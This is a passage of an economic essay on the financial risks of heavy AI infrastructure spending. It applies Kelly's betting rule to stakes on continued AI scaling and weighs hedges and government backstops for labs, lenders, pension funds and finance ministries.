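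That is more reassuring about a fall in share prices than about a wave of defaults. A fund that owns shares outright can wait for the price to recover, but one that borrowed to buy them may have to sell government bonds to raise cash, and the Bank of England fears that a more severe shock could spread this way. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt, and Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November that "it is hard to know where risk resides". When the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 market contacts that autumn, 87 percent named AI as a notable risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May.

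In its October forecast, the International Monetary Fund expects world growth to rise from 3.1 percent in 2026 to 3.4 percent in 2027, even though it assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A gentle slowdown in AI spending therefore need not cause a recession, though the forecast also assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March. A sudden fall would be more dangerous, because the AI boom has been offsetting the damage from expensive oil. Countries that export chips would probably suffer early, since the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment.

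Investors have heard many such warnings. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists false alarms that include the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025 and Sam Altman's admission that an AI bubble existed. Share prices reached new highs after each one. As with forecasts of a technical plateau, a few years of false alarms are weak evidence about the chance of a crash next year. Borrowers also had far more debt in 2026 than in 2023.

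### Why an investor who can be ruined should bet less

An investor who maximises expected value should put everything she has into any bet with a good enough average return, and borrow to bet more if she can. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly published a different rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. This gives the fastest long-run growth for someone who faces similar bets repeatedly.

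Suppose that a stake in AI gains 50 percent if scaling continues and loses 80 percent if it stalls (the figures are invented). If p is the chance of a stall and f is the share of her wealth that she invests, her expected growth is

(1 − p)·ln(1 + 0.5f) + p·ln(1 − 0.8f)

This is highest when

f = (1 − p)/0.8 − p/0.5

| Chance of a stall | Expected return on the stake | Share of wealth to invest under Kelly's rule |
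|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.5% | 109% |
| 10% | 37% | 92.5% |
| 20% | 24% | 60% |
| 30% | 11% | 27.5% |
| 40% | −2% | 0 |

With a 20 percent chance of a stall, she should keep 40 percent of her wealth out of AI, even though the average return is 24 percent. Suppose she starts with $100, bets ten times, and gets the typical result of eight gains and two stalls. She ends up with $103 if she bets everything each time, and $221 if she bets 60 percent each time. Betting everything has an average result of $859, but nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 11 percent of investors who never experience a stall.

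Borrowing makes this worse. If she borrows to invest twice her wealth, a stall costs her 160 percent of it, leaving her in debt by 60 percent of what she started with. Any stake above 125 percent of her wealth bankrupts her the first time scaling stalls. Even if the chance of a stall is only 10 percent per bet, she has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten bets of twice her wealth. Yet she would choose this strategy if she considered only expected value, because her average wealth after ten bets is 357 times what she started with if her lenders absorb the losses she can't pay.

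Kelly's rule is still too risky for most people. An investor who followed it at a 10 percent chance of a stall would lose 74 percent of her wealth if scaling stalled, a loss few pension trustees could explain to their members. Halving the stake halves that loss and keeps about two-thirds of the expected growth. Nobody knows the probability precisely, but if 10 and 20 percent seem equally likely, the investor can apply the rule to their average, 15 percent, which gives a stake of 76 percent.

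The rule also matters less to someone who risks little. A saver with 2 percent of her money in a neocloud can sensibly want the company to maximise expected value, because its failure would barely affect her. The company's employees and lenders have more reason to object. But if the saver's other funds own chip makers, cloud companies and their bonds, a plateau in scaling would hurt all these investments at once, so she should apply the rule to their combined total.

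### The case for spending heavily anyway

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He said Alphabet could use any excess AI infrastructure for its other products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar argument in a podcast interview in September 2025. He said it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but he saw a greater risk in being too slow if superintelligence came sooner than expected.

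Amodei has been more worried about timing. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained that Anthropic has to order computing power well before it knows how much customers will want. If it bought a trillion dollars' worth a year, assuming revenue would keep growing tenfold annually, and revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save it from bankruptcy. The same purchase would also bankrupt it if revenue grew only fivefold a year, or if the growth came a year late. Starting from $10 billion, two years of tenfold growth gives $1 trillion, while two years of fivefold growth gives $250 billion.

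The three men may agree about scaling. In 2024, Alphabet could pay for its data centres out of its advertising profits, so it was betting a modest share of its wealth. Anthropic's whole business is AI, and ordering enough computing capacity for the best case would have put the entire company at risk. Under Kelly's rule, the two companies should stake very different amounts, relative to the size of the opportunity, even if they agreed on every probability.

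Pichai's argument is weaker now that Alphabet spends more cash than it brings in, and it is also weaker for any company that borrows because its rivals do. Fortune (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described AI companies' borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", because they expect such high returns that they hardly care what interest they pay. That makes sense if the returns come, but a company that will borrow at any interest rate ignores that a high rate can be a sign that lenders doubt its plans.

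The market veteran Ed Yardeni argues that tighter finance could prolong the boom by directing capital to better projects and reducing overinvestment. This is plausible if lenders refuse the weakest projects first, as they seemed to do in the autumn, but not if they panic and refuse everyone.

### Hedges against a plateau

A company can reduce its losses in a plateau, but most of the ways to do so cost something if scaling continues.

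| Who | Hedge | Cost if scaling continues |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Shorter computing contracts; selling shares instead of borrowing | Higher rent, less compute than bolder rivals, and a smaller share of the profits for existing owners |
| Lender | Smaller loans, faster repayment, and sites that other tenants could use | Borrowers go to less cautious lenders |
| Pension fund | A limit on total AI exposure, including bonds and private credit | Lower returns than the market |
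| Finance ministry | Stress tests, and budgets that do not rely on taxes from the AI boom | Less money for spending or tax cuts during the boom |

Suppose a lab can rent computing power for five years at $1 billion a year, or one year at a time at $1.3 billion a year. If scaling hit a plateau after the first year and the lab had no further use for the compute, the short contract would save $3.7 billion. If scaling continued, the short contract would cost an extra $1.5 billion over the five years. On average, the short contract is cheaper only if the chance of that plateau is above 29 percent. If the lab could sublet unused compute at half price, that threshold would rise to 47 percent. A lab that could not survive a plateau under the long contract should be willing to pay for flexibility at lower probabilities.

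When a lab signs a shorter contract, it shifts risk to the data centre's owner, who has to find another tenant if the lab leaves. But a reusable site reduces the total loss. Suppose a $10 billion data centre consists of $6 billion of chips and $4 billion of land, buildings and power equipment, and a plateau cuts the value of the chips by 80 percent. If other businesses want the site and it loses only a quarter of its value, $4.2 billion remains. If it is remote and suits only huge training runs, it might lose three-quarters, which leaves $2.2 billion. Before lending, a lender can ask who else would rent the site and whether they could use its grid connection.

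A pension fund may own far more AI debt than its managers realise. Advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of the investment-grade bonds that American non-financial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6 percent in 2023, so a fund that tracks the bond market has been lending more to AI every year. If a quarter of the fund's assets are also in AI shares and those shares fall by 60 percent, it loses 15 percent of its money before any loss on bonds. Cutting the shares to 15 percent of its assets would reduce that loss to 9 percent, but a 50 percent rise in AI shares would then add only 7.5 percent to the fund instead of 12.5 percent.

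A finance ministry cannot sell its exposure to the economy, so it mainly needs to know where the losses would fall. A useful stress test might assume that AI revenue is 40 percent below forecast, used chips lose half their value, and no lender renews a data-centre loan for a year. Each bank and insurer would then report its losses, including losses from funds it lends to. Federal Reserve staff have begun modelling scenarios that range from a growth boom to an AI disappointment. The Bank of England is running a wider exercise on private markets but will not publish the full results until the second quarter of 2027, and companies will have borrowed much more by then.

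Regulators could also limit lending to data centres now. That would reduce losses if scaling plateaued, but it could push construction abroad, leaving the government with fewer chips under its jurisdiction if AI progress later accelerated. Requiring companies to disclose their leases and guarantees has a much smaller downside. In a plateau, it would show lenders who owes what, and it would barely slow sound projects.

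### When someone else bears the loss

The firm's data centre from the start of this account gains $4 billion if demand grows and loses $8 billion in a plateau. With a 35 percent chance of a plateau, it loses $0.2 billion on average, so it isn't worth building. But if the owners put in only $2 billion and borrow the rest, they can lose no more than $2 billion, so their expected profit is 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 2, or $1.9 billion. The lenders expect to lose 0.35 × 6, or $2.1 billion.

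Lenders who understood the risk would charge the owners an extra $3.2 billion, to be paid if demand grew. That would turn the owners' expected profit into an expected loss of $0.2 billion and stop the project. But if lenders expected the government to cover half their losses in a plateau, they would need only $1.6 billion extra. The owners would then expect to make about $0.85 billion and would go ahead, while taxpayers would expect to lose $1.05 billion. This would happen even without a government promise, as long as lenders believed the government would step in.

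In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal backstop, or public guarantee, could make it cheaper to finance chips. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. A government might still feel forced to support struggling companies in a crisis if they supplied its army or hospitals.

Private investors can also spend too much because they are racing each other. When a company builds early to take customers from a rival, its gain is partly the rival's loss, so the country gains less than either company's accounts suggest. But investors don't capture all the benefits of their spending. Users keep much of the benefit when AI becomes cheaper, and when investors go bankrupt, a new owner can buy their data centres at a discount and run them. The Federal Reserve compares today's construction with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far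 more optical fibre than they could sell. Many of their investors lost heavily, but later internet companies could still use the cables.

A government can therefore let owners and shareholders take their losses while it protects bank deposits and keeps essential services running. It has to announce this before a crisis, because lenders set interest rates when they make the loan. It also has to decide how to treat losses that it causes itself. If it used emergency powers to halt training runs, lenders would probably demand compensation, and the more they had lent against future growth, the harder it would be for ministers to order a halt. If the law that creates those powers also set the rules for compensation, lenders could price that risk in advance.
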